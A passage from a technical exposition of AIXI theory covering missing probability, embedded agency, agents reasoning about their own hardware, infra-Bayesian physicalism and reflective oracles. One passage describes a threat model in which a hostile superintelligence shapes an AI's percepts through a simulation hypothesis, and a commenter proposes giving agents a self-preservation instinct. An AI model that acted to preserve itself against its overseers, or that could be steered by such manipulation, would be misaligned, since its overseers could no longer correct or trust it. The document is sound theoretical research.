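With p = 0.3, the agent chooses the risky action and starts with an estimated risk of 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35. Each survival doubles the odds that the action is harmless. After ten survivals the estimate is about 0.001, although the true risk is still 0.5 and only one agent in 1,024 survives that long. With p = 0.2, the agent always chooses the safe action, so it never learns about the risky one and its estimate of that action's risk stays at 0.4.

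Martin and colleagues make the same point with an AIXI agent that never jumps off a cliff. The agent becomes certain that it will live forever on the path it follows, but it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Missing probability, or semimeasure loss, does not necessarily mean that the agent dies. A program in the mixture may get stuck and fail to predict what happens next while the world goes on as before. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and Wyeth repeats this doubt in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of their work.

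The lower bound proved by Wood and colleagues supports this doubt, although it covers only sequences without actions. It guarantees a comparatively large loss after 2^1000 cycles, for example, because that number has a short description, but nothing suggests that an agent would be in special danger then.

Wyeth and Hutter therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference between ignorance and known risk with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the others are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. One can represent this knowledge with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. A bet that pays 1 if the marble is blue has an expected payoff of 0 under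 the most pessimistic distribution in the set.

For an environment with missing probability, Wyeth and Hutter consider a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns that probability to possible continuations of the history in a different way. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility under any of these distributions. For their semimeasures, this equals the Choquet integral, an average that Gustave Choquet developed in the 1950s for probabilities that need not be additive.

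The calculation starts with the lowest possible payoff and adds each further gain multiplied by its guaranteed probability. For a risky action with possible rewards 1 and 2, a reward of at least 1 is guaranteed and the additional 1 has a guaranteed probability of 1/2, so the result is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. When missing probability means death, the action is worth only 2 × 1/2 = 1.

Always choosing the risky action is now worth Σ 2^−t (1 + 2^−t) = 4/3 over the whole future, which is more than the safe action's 1, so the agent takes the risk. The worst continuation it considers still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because 1 is the lowest reward on the list of possible rewards. If the list also included 0, the worst continuation would give 0 forever and the value would be 2/3 again, even though the environment never actually gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations always give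 the same value when rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward. We therefore can't tell which interpretation is right using the standard choice of rewards between 0 and 1.

Death and the worst continuation differ when a constant is added to every reward. Gal and Niculescu (2020), in *A Nonlinear Extension of Korovkin's Theorem*, list translation invariance among the basic properties of the Choquet integral, meaning that adding a constant to every payoff adds that constant, multiplied by the total measure, to the integral. The total here is 1, so the added constant raises or lowers the value of all policies equally. It also changes the reward of the worst continuation, but the reward for death stays at 0.

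A third option is to rescale the predictions, as in μ_norm, but rescaling makes the risky action look harmless. The table compares all three treatments, first with the original rewards and then with 3 subtracted from each reward.

| Treatment of missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, rewards − 3 | Risky, rewards − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
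| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Shifting the rewards changes the agent's preference only under the death interpretation. This doesn't make the interpretation wrong, because an agent that can really die escapes future losses by dying. Wyeth and Hutter concede a different weakness in the worst-case rule, that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling might be better.

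The worst-case rule has a computational advantage. Under it, a program can approximate the best achievable value from below if it can approximate the utility from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative. As the program's estimate of the probability that a history continues rises, it includes more losses, so its estimate of the value falls. Wyeth and Hutter add that this advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI, which only require estimates that converge.

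In return, the death interpretation lets designers assign any utility to a history that ends, such as a high one if the agent had finished its task. The worst-case rule always gives such a history the utility of its worst continuation, so designers cannot use it to express this preference.

### What stops the percepts

The semimeasure loss is the probability that the agent will never receive another percept, and therefore never act or collect reward again. This lets the agent weigh a risk of death against other outcomes. But the same loss of 0.25 could come from an explosion, a power cut or a simulation stuck in a loop. If the percepts and their probabilities are otherwise the same, all three are the same environment ν.

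A model can also represent the agent's destruction without missing probability. It might predict that after a rock crushes the agent's computer, the camera image will be black and the reward 0 forever, whatever the agent does. By the equivalence theorem, this future has the same value as one in which percepts end. If the model instead predicts that the reward signal will stick at 1, being crushed has the highest possible value.

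Conversely, suppose somebody switches the computer off for a century and then restarts it from exactly where it stopped. The next percept arrives in the next cycle, with no missing probability, because the theory measures time only in cycles. Whether a stopped agent is dead or paused depends on what happens to the machine, which is not part of ν.

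## Can the agent reason about the machine it runs on?

A real agent would run on a computer that could overheat, lose its memory or break. The function ν can represent many of the consequences, because they affect the percepts, but it can't represent a change in how the agent chooses its actions.

### A weight above the computer

Suppose the agent's computer stands under a shelf with a heavy weight on it. In each of three cycles, the right lever pays a coin and the left lever pays nothing. In cycle 1 only, the right lever also knocks the weight onto the computer, damaging it so badly that it can only output "left" from then on. An agent that starts with the right lever therefore collects one coin in total, but an agent that starts with the left lever can collect two.

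An environment can represent the aftermath in at least three ways. As in the case of the rock that crushes the computer, the percepts can stop, or the camera image can go black and the reward can stay at 0. In the third, the camera still shows the room, but later actions have no effect, so neither lever produces a reward.

In each case, starting with the right lever is worth one coin and starting with the left is worth two. An agent sure of any one of the three would leave the weight alone.

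But none of them is what really happens. The levers still work after the fall, and the right one would give a reward if the computer could output "right". In the product formula for ν^π(h_3), the policy supplies the factors π(a_2 | h_1) and π(a_3 | h_2) for the last two pulls. Once the weight has fallen, the damaged computer's probabilities, 1 for left and 0 for right, should replace them, but changing ν changes only the environment's factors. The mixture ξ doesn't help, because every environment in it is multiplied by the same policy factors. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly describe AIXI as an agent that believes its policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

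An agent that knows how the levers work therefore expects three coins from starting with the right lever, so it drops the weight on its own computer. A false belief that the levers stop paying after the weight falls would save it. If the agent gives probability p to an environment where they stop, starting with the right lever is worth 3 − 2p coins, so it leaves the weight alone when p is greater than 1/2. Until the weight falls, this environment and the true one predict the same percepts, so p depends on the lengths of their programs. If the exception for the fallen weight takes ten extra bits to describe, p is about 0.001.

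The fall itself doesn't change p. Suppose an engineer repairs the computer after cycle 3 and restarts the agent with its complete history: right, coin, left, nothing, left, nothing. Both environments give these percepts probability 1 given these actions, so their relative weights stay the same. The two left pulls are the obvious sign of damage, because an agent that knew the levers would never have chosen them. But Bayes' rule for ν takes the actions as given, so an agent can treat a strange action as evidence only if it also predicts its own actions.

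### Altered memory

Each policy factor π(a_t | h_(t−1)) is conditioned on the true history. If somebody edits the agent's memory, the agent acts on a different history g, so the correct factor is π(a_t | g), and no choice of the environment ν can replace the first factor with the second.

An environment can represent some kinds of tampering indirectly. If somebody inserts a false percept into the record, the agent treats it as a percept that really arrived. If the true environment μ gives that percept probability zero, μ's weight drops to zero permanently. But AIXI's class M also contains a version of μ with an exception at that point, which can take μ's place in the agent's predictions. Each forgery that needs a separate exception adds bits to the description of this version, so the agent's predictions get worse as forgeries accumulate. The agent also has trouble learning that tampering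 occurs, because its evidence is in the memory that somebody is editing.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) study agents whose environment can modify their memory. They show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. To see why this is plausible, suppose an agent gets a reward if its first two pulls are on different levers, but the environment wipes its memory before each pull. A deterministic agent pulls the same lever both times and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets the reward half the time. In AIXI's theory, where memory is perfect, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

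### Time and energy

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a game in which thinking has physical effects. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or try to take all ten by cracking the box, which requires an enormous calculation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat coming from the agent, and the box destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot.

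Soares concludes that no pair of an agent and an environment captures this game. Two agents can have the same policy even though one works out the code for the box and the other finds it in a table that someone stored in its memory. Both output the same action after the same history, so ν must give both the same chance of each reward. But in the game, the first agent gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes.

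An environment can still represent the heat that one particular computer produces after each history. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. It searches through a huge number of these programs in every cycle, whatever action it then takes, so its computer always produces enough heat for the box to destroy the prizes. The agent can learn this easily, but the knowledge is useless because none of its actions reduces its computation. If one of its actions turned on a fan, it could learn to take that action.

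### The agent's place in the world

To predict percepts, a program that simulates a whole universe must also specify which physical signals count as the agent's observations and where the agent's actions enter the simulation. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, call these specifications bridge rules. AIXI's environments can include them, but they make the programs longer.

The extra length matters little for prediction, since 20 more bits raise the bound on total squared error by about 14. Kosoy and Appel point out that learning to act can be much slower. An agent rewarded only for entering the correct 20-bit password may need about a million attempts.

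They also object that bridge rules give the observer an unjustified special status. "All pixels are black" is a short description of a percept, so a program that predicts something bizarre after a black image is only slightly longer than one that doesn't. AIXI must therefore take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of nature. A physical law with the same exception would be very complicated, because it would have to describe the camera, which is a complicated object.

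A hostile agent could exploit the description length that bridge rules add to a hypothesis. In Kosoy and Appel's scenario, a superintelligence in another possible universe simulates the AI's surroundings and makes the percepts easy to locate there. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the real-world hypothesis, it starts with 2^100 times the weight. The simulator can then make the percepts diverge from reality at a chosen moment to influence the real AI's actions.

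No bridge rule can make the agent's existence depend on physics. The framework assumes that an agent is there to receive the first percept, so a hypothesis gains no support from explaining how such an agent came about. Kosoy and Appel contrast this with the theory of evolution, which gains support because it explains our own existence. AIXI could accept evolution because of its predictions about bacteria, but not because it explains how the agent came to exist.

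### Copies

Suppose somebody copies the agent's complete state onto nine other computers. One of the ten agents then sees a red room, and the other nine see green rooms. An environment returns one percept per cycle to one agent, so it can give green probability 9/10 or 1/2, but it can't represent that both colours occur.

After repeated copying, the copies don't all reach the same answer, though each reasons correctly from its own history. Most end up with records that are about nine-tenths green and learn to expect green, but a few have mostly red records and learn to expect red.

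Copies with identical histories also act identically if their policy is deterministic. An environment can represent this only as a mechanism that imitates whatever action the agent takes. If the agent has always pulled left, its history fits this mechanism and one that always pulls left equally well. The difference matters when the agent considers pulling right, because the first mechanism would then pull right too, while the second would still pull left.

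### The case against AIXI as an ideal

In the post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a game that an agent can win only by rewriting its own program. A robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1 and meets another robot, Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob has visibly committed itself to handing over its own cargo. To check, Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer, which must contain a simple program that drops the cargo and does nothing else that turn.

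A small fixed program wins this game. AIXItl can't win, however long it trains, because its program occupies the registers and its actions affect only the output register. Soares concedes that AIXItl could design a winning program for Rob if it ran outside the game, but he objects that a real agent always runs inside its environment.

One could connect AIXItl's output to its own program. Soares replies that the result would no longer be AIXItl after the first step, so the proofs about AIXItl wouldn't apply to it. The new program might no longer even have a model of its environment.

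In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the fault lies in Solomonoff induction. LessWrong Wiki's summary of the piece describes a "Cartesian barrier" between the predictor and the programs that might produce its percepts. The term refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Only the bits of percepts and actions can cross this barrier, but a computable version of AIXI would be a physical object, which its surroundings could affect in other ways.

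In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, must optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'". Their example is an agent called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the rest of her environment. They contrast her with Alexei, whose situation AIXI models well. Emmy also has to worry that parts of her own reasoning might start to pursue other goals.

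MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that embedded agents face different problems from the one AIXI solves, so approximating AIXI's solution more closely would not be enough. Soares gives the example of AIXItl, which considers only programs that run for at most t steps per cycle but takes more than t steps per cycle itself. Any program that simulates a world containing AIXItl must take at least as long, so AIXItl assigns zero probability to its own existence.

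He also explains that the function ν lets AIXI predict the results of actions it doesn't take. To predict what would happen if it pulled a different lever, AIXI runs an environment's program with that action as input. If the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, that world contains only the action the agent actually takes, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the agent to act differently. A theory of embedded agents needs another way to define what would happen if it did.

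### What an agent can learn about its hardware

Several commenters on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* replied that AIXI can learn to protect its hardware without knowing that it is that hardware. One imagined an AIXI robot with a camera and a mirror. The programs that best predict the robot's percepts would come to simulate a robot, including the motors through which its actions take effect. They would therefore predict that its actions would stop having those effects if the motors were destroyed.

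Another commenter pointed out that AIXI considers environments in which its actions eventually stop mattering and a "successor" takes over. The successor can be a damaged computer or an improved one, but not AIXI itself, which is uncomputable. So the agent can compare a future in which it is damaged with one in which it isn't.

This reply works for the falling weight if the agent has relevant experience. Suppose it has watched falling weights crush twenty other computers, each of which then stopped controlling its machine. A program that treats all the computers alike may now be shorter than one that makes an exception for the computer that produces the agent's own actions, in which case the simplicity prior would favour caution. But the agent needs this evidence before a weight falls on its own computer, a difficulty that another commenter raised about self-modification in general.

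In his answer, Soares considers a subtler kind of damage. He argues that AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny to prevent a cosmic ray from interfering" with its reasoning program, because it assumes it will keep acting like AIXItl. Whether he is right depends on where the fault occurs.

Suppose the right lever always pays a coin and the left lever never does. In every tenth cycle, a cosmic ray hits the computer, which then outputs a lever at random and recovers before the next cycle. Each hit costs the agent half a coin on average. The agent could put up a shield for 0.1 coins, for a net saving of 0.4 coins per hit.

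AIXI never buys the shield once it has learned how the levers work. In its history, every right pull paid and no left pull did, and it assumes that it will pull right in the tenth cycle. It therefore expects one coin per cycle, but it gets 0.95 on average. More data doesn't correct this overestimate, because AIXI already predicts percepts perfectly given its actions. The theorem that an agent learns the value of its own policy doesn't apply, since the computer isn't following that policy. A much simpler learner that compared its average income with and without the shield would notice the difference.

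If the ray instead hits the cable between the computer and the levers, the agent's record includes cases where it output "right" and got nothing. AIXI can learn this pattern and will buy the shield. The commenters are right about faults that occur after the agent has recorded its action, and Soares is right about faults that affect the choice itself. When the fault affects the choice, an environment in which the levers fail could make the agent behave correctly, but that environment is inconsistent with the agent's record.

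One commenter proposed a design that avoids part of the problem. AIXItl runs as a virtual machine, and each of its actions is a program for the robot to execute. The robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the program and then restores the backup. This lets AIXItl rewrite the robot's program, with the new program being an action that has effects in an environment. The commenter acknowledged that AIXItl still has no control over the backup and doesn't understand that it might die.

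### Errors that the agent can't survive

Even if the right environment has positive weight, the agent may have to make a fatal mistake to find it. A commenter who thought that AIXI could reason about self-modification agreed that this was a hard problem. An agent that experiments with its own program can easily destroy itself before it has learned enough to be careful. The commenter suggested giving the agent an instinct for self-preservation, or a guardian to protect it while it learns.

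Every agent faces this difficulty, since none can learn to avoid every possible trap. People also don't learn about lethal falls by trying them. They start with inherited fears and their parents warn them, which is roughly what the commenter proposed for AIXI.

Soares said he was claiming only that an AIXItl in the physical world would not be an ideal agent. He was not claiming that Solomonoff's rule cannot learn such facts, so the disagreement was narrower than it first seemed. The shield example supports his position, since the agent never learns to protect itself even though no fatal error occurs.

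### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* starts from the universe instead. In its first model, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides which program it gets. An external computer with unlimited power still runs the program.

Their second model removes the external computer. The agent is now a string of bits p_t in the environment, such as the contents of one tape of a Turing machine, and the environment's own laws determine how it changes. Let ρ be a probability distribution that represents the designers' knowledge of the world. The value of an agent with the history p_1:t−1 is

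V(p_1:t−1) = Σ ρ(p_t | p_1:t−1) · [γ_t u(p_1:t) + V(p_1:t)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states p_t, u is a utility function and γ_t is the discount. The best agent is the initial program p_1 with the highest value, among programs of at most l bits.

This equation has no actions or percepts. AIXI chooses the best action in every cycle, whereas here somebody chooses the best program once, before the first cycle, and ρ determines everything else. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, though they too are part of the environment.

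Damage is easy to express in this model. Suppose u counts coins, and ρ turns the program that starts with the right lever into one that always outputs "left". The model then correctly assigns that program a value of one coin, and assigns two to the program that starts with the left lever. The model also covers altered memory and the time spent thinking, because memory and computation are processes in the environment.

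Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them or fend them off. After the first steps, the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may disappear, making it unclear which part of the grid is the agent and when it has died.

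Most of AIXI's guarantees do not hold in this model. Even in the first version, no agent is eventually as good as every other agent in all environments, because an environment that can read programs can give reward 0 forever to one particular program and reward 1 to all others. In AIXI's theory, an environment can respond only to an agent's actions, so two programs with the same policy always have the same value.

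The distribution ρ is another weakness. Soares objects that it must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the model gives little guidance on how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the second model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

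### Asking which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel identify the agent with a program and ask which programs the universe runs. A hypothesis in their theory is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own, and the agent can be uncertain about both.

They build on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed for worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely. It judges policies by the worst distribution in a credal set, much like the worst-case treatment of missing probability. The AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives a simple example in which an agent sees one bit a day and has a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones.

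Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to decide whether the universe runs a program. Roughly, it tests whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved identically in both cases, it would be no evidence that the program was running.

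This requires real uncertainty about what programs output. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities the transform would more or less imply that all programs are always running. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it can't consider how the world would differ if the answer were different.

When the agent considers a policy, it takes responsibility for its action after a history h only if the universe really runs its program on h and on every earlier part of h. AIXI's product formula lacks this condition. After the weight falls, the computer no longer runs the agent's program, so the agent's policy doesn't affect the later pulls. The levers can still work, and the agent doesn't need to believe anything false about them.

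In this theory, a hypothesis can contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many, and hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely have more influence on the agent's decisions. The agent doesn't need bridge rules, because it locates itself by finding where its program runs. It can also value things it never perceives. For instance, it can value diamonds by valuing universes that run the physics in which diamonds exist.

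In the original version, this comes with a strange restriction on what the agent can want, called the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy's example in the comments is an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. It must rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and having only one at least as high as having neither. A selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst possible outcome, and it can never count an extra copy of itself as a harm, even if the copy has a terrible life.

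Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They consider several explanations, including a flaw in their formalism. A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the restriction with new definitions.

In the 2021 paper, Kosoy and Appel prove basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets and a finite number of cycles. They also prove that their theory agrees with the older one when a clear boundary separates the agent from its environment, as long as the agent's computer can't simulate the agent in situations that don't occur. But they have no bounds on how much reward the agent loses while it learns, so the theory does not yet have a counterpart to AIXI's convergence theorems. AIXI also has no obvious physicalist version, because the theory needs the agent's source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has none.

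### Agents inside a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the agent's limited size. The environment can carry out any computation, and every part of it changes according to the same local rule. The Game of Life is again the example. An agent is a machine simulated in a finite region of this environment, with separate cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

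The environment can affect AIXI only through percepts. In the Game of Life, by contrast, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so an agent occupying a square of 100 by 100 cells has a border of 404 cells that can affect it in the next step. A glider that reaches an unprotected part of this border can rewrite the agent's internal state without passing through its inputs.

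Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some fixed number of steps, the outside world affects the agent's internal state only through the input cells, then the rest of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process for the agent. Summing over the hidden states then gives a function ν, as in AIXI's theory. That theory assumes that agent and environment are separate, whereas here their separation is a physical condition that a region of the world may or may not satisfy.

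The agent in this model always has less capacity than its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues use this to study continual learning, in which an agent keeps adapting because it can never store a complete solution. Their objective, interactivity, favours behaviour that becomes more complex but remains predictable from the agent's past experience. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. In their experiments, deep linear networks achieved higher interactivity as they grew, while interactivity was hard to sustain in deep nonlinear networks.

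Because the agents have limited capacity, none can keep a mixture over all computable environments as AIXI does, and AIXI's error bounds don't apply to them. Interactivity doesn't require an external reward. A high interactivity score shows that an agent keeps learning to predict its own changing behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent accomplishes anything or keeps its hardware intact.

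## Can an environment contain an agent as powerful as the one acting in it?

An environment in AIXI's class M may contain other agents, such as a chess program or a simple learner, because M includes everything a computer can simulate. But no environment in M can contain a second AIXI, because choosing AIXI's actions is a harder computation than approximating any environment in M from below. AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include a world with another AIXI in it.

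### How hard is AIXI to compute?

Leike and Hutter proved that no program computes AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine sets the weights. If one did, a computable environment μ could run it, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program prints, and give reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would always follow the program, so it would never get a reward. This leads to the same contradiction as in Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring. V_ξ^∗ would have to tend to zero, but it can't fall below w_μ, because under μ a different action would bring the full value of 1.

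No program can approximate AIXI's policy from below either. For each action, such a program would print numbers that never decrease and that converge to 1 if AIXI takes the action and to 0 if it doesn't. As soon as an action's number rose above 0, we would know that AIXI takes that action, so the policy would be computable after all.

The difficulty comes from comparing values. Like the mixture's predictions, a value is a ratio, so a program's estimates of it may go up and down before they settle. If the left lever is worth 0.6 and the right lever 0.5, the estimates eventually rank the levers correctly, but if both are worth exactly 0.5, their order may keep changing forever. A program could resolve such ties with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever halts.

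The table gives the known results for the definition of value that counts each reward when it arrives.

| What a program has to find | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Probability of percepts under ξ or any environment in M | Approximation from below |
| Probability of the next percept under ξ | Guesses that converge |
| An action within a fixed distance ε of the best | Guesses that converge |
| AIXI's exact action | Guesses that converge, with the help of a halting oracle |

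A function is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be useful for practical research. AIXI meets this standard if its actions are allowed to be slightly suboptimal, within a tolerance ε that can shrink towards zero over time.

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable with no missing probability, a program can find an action and verify that it is within ε of the best. Planning is harder with the mixture. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment with two levers. Once the observations have specified a number n, one lever gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the n-th program halts, and otherwise the percepts end. Any policy within 1/9 of the best therefore reveals, by its choice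 of lever, whether the program halts.

### Two AIXIs in one game

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose two AIXIs play this game forever and see each other's coins. For player 1, the game and player 2 together form a single environment. A program that approximated this environment from below could compute player 2's choices, but no program can compute AIXI's choices. The environment is therefore not in M and has no weight in player 1's mixture.

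The bound on prediction errors and the theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy both require the true environment to have positive weight, so neither applies here. AIXI could still predict well. If player 2 settled on heads forever, a very simple environment in M would predict the same percepts, and player 1 would learn to rely on it. But the theory doesn't guarantee that player 2 will become this predictable.

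Giving every environment access to a halting oracle would enlarge the class to include environments that contain AIXI. But the best agent for this larger class is harder to compute than AIXI, and no environment in the class contains it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

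### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists ran into this difficulty before anyone proposed AIXI. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, observe each other's actions, and choose best responses to their beliefs. They assumed that each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called the grain of truth. They proved that under this condition play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

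The theorem is useful only if rational players can satisfy the condition. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property exist, including one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class consists of strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player puts on these strategies, its best response is also in the class.

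Leike and colleagues point out that if one more strategy, tit-for-tat, is added, the class no longer contains every best response. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. A patient player caught in mutual defection may want to cooperate once to find out whether its opponent will cooperate in return. No strategy in the enlarged class cooperates right after the opponent has defected, so the class does not contain this best response. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

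John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that in games like matching pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
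- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Matching pennies shows why two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. If each program runs the other, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on forever, so neither ever shows a coin. Now suppose that both could predict correctly. If player 1 will show heads, player 2 foresees this and shows tails. Player 1 foresees that and shows tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that it will show heads. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the opponent would now be a program that uses a halting oracle.

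### What a reflective oracle does

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. These programs can also toss coins, so their outputs have probabilities. A query asks whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than a given fraction p. The oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may choose between the two at random.

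In the version that Leike and colleagues use, programs output 0 or 1, and the oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every query:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must return 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must return 0.

In all other cases the oracle can return either 1 or 0. For a program that always halts, this happens only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, but for a program that may run forever, it can happen over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must return 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above 0.7, but it can return either when p is from 0.5 to 0.7.

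This freedom eliminates missing probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires the oracle to switch from 1 to 0 at a single threshold, say 0.6. Another program can find the threshold by binary search, then output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. It never runs T, so it still produces an output when T gets stuck.

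### A program that contradicts the oracle

A diagonal argument defeats a predictor by constructing a program that reads the prediction and does the opposite. Let T be a program that queries the oracle on whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. T outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0.

Write z for the probability that the oracle returns 1. T then outputs 1 with probability 1 − z, which leaves three cases.

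- If z is less than 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always return 1, so z would be 1.
- If z is greater than 1/2, T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always return 0, so z would be 0.
- If z is exactly 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is free to randomise, so it can return 1 half the time.

Only the last case is consistent. An oracle that had to give a fixed answer would always be wrong about T, because T outputs the opposite of the answer it receives. An oracle can avoid this by answering randomly. If T's query uses 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives z = 0.3, and T outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all queries at once.

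The same mechanism settles matching pennies. Let player 2 show heads with probability q. Player 1 then wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q,

and shows heads if the oracle indicates that this is more than 1/2. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so it asks the corresponding question about 1 − p, where p is now the probability that player 1 shows heads. If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, player 2 would always show tails, and q would be 0. A value of q below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both players therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each consults the oracle once and never simulates the other, so there is no endless loop.

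Some games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a one-round game, some reflective oracle makes the players play that equilibrium. The oracle the drivers share would determine which side they choose, without any reasoning about the road.

### A class that contains its own best agents

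*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses such an oracle to build a predictor that can learn about worlds containing the predictor itself. One of these worlds always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely, and there the predictor converges to the correct probability, 1/2. The paper also defines a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds containing other reflective AIXIs.

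Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider all environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce, with any missing probability filled in as above. This class contains every computable environment. The mixture ξ of the environments in the class, with its missing probability also filled in, belongs to the class and dominates every environment in it.

The best policy for any environment in the class needs no stronger device than the same oracle. To choose between actions α and β after a history h, the agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

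(V^∗(hα) − V^∗(hβ) + 1)/2

does so with probability greater than 1/2. If α is better, the oracle must return 1, and if β is better, it must return 0. If the two are tied, the oracle may return anything, and either action is fine. The ties that make AIXI's exact action so hard to compute are therefore harmless here.

The other players' policies can now be part of the environment. Combining a game with the policies of several reflective AIXIs gives another program that uses the oracle, so the resulting environment is in the class and has positive weight. The guarantees about prediction and the value of the agent's own policy therefore hold even though the environment contains equally powerful agents.

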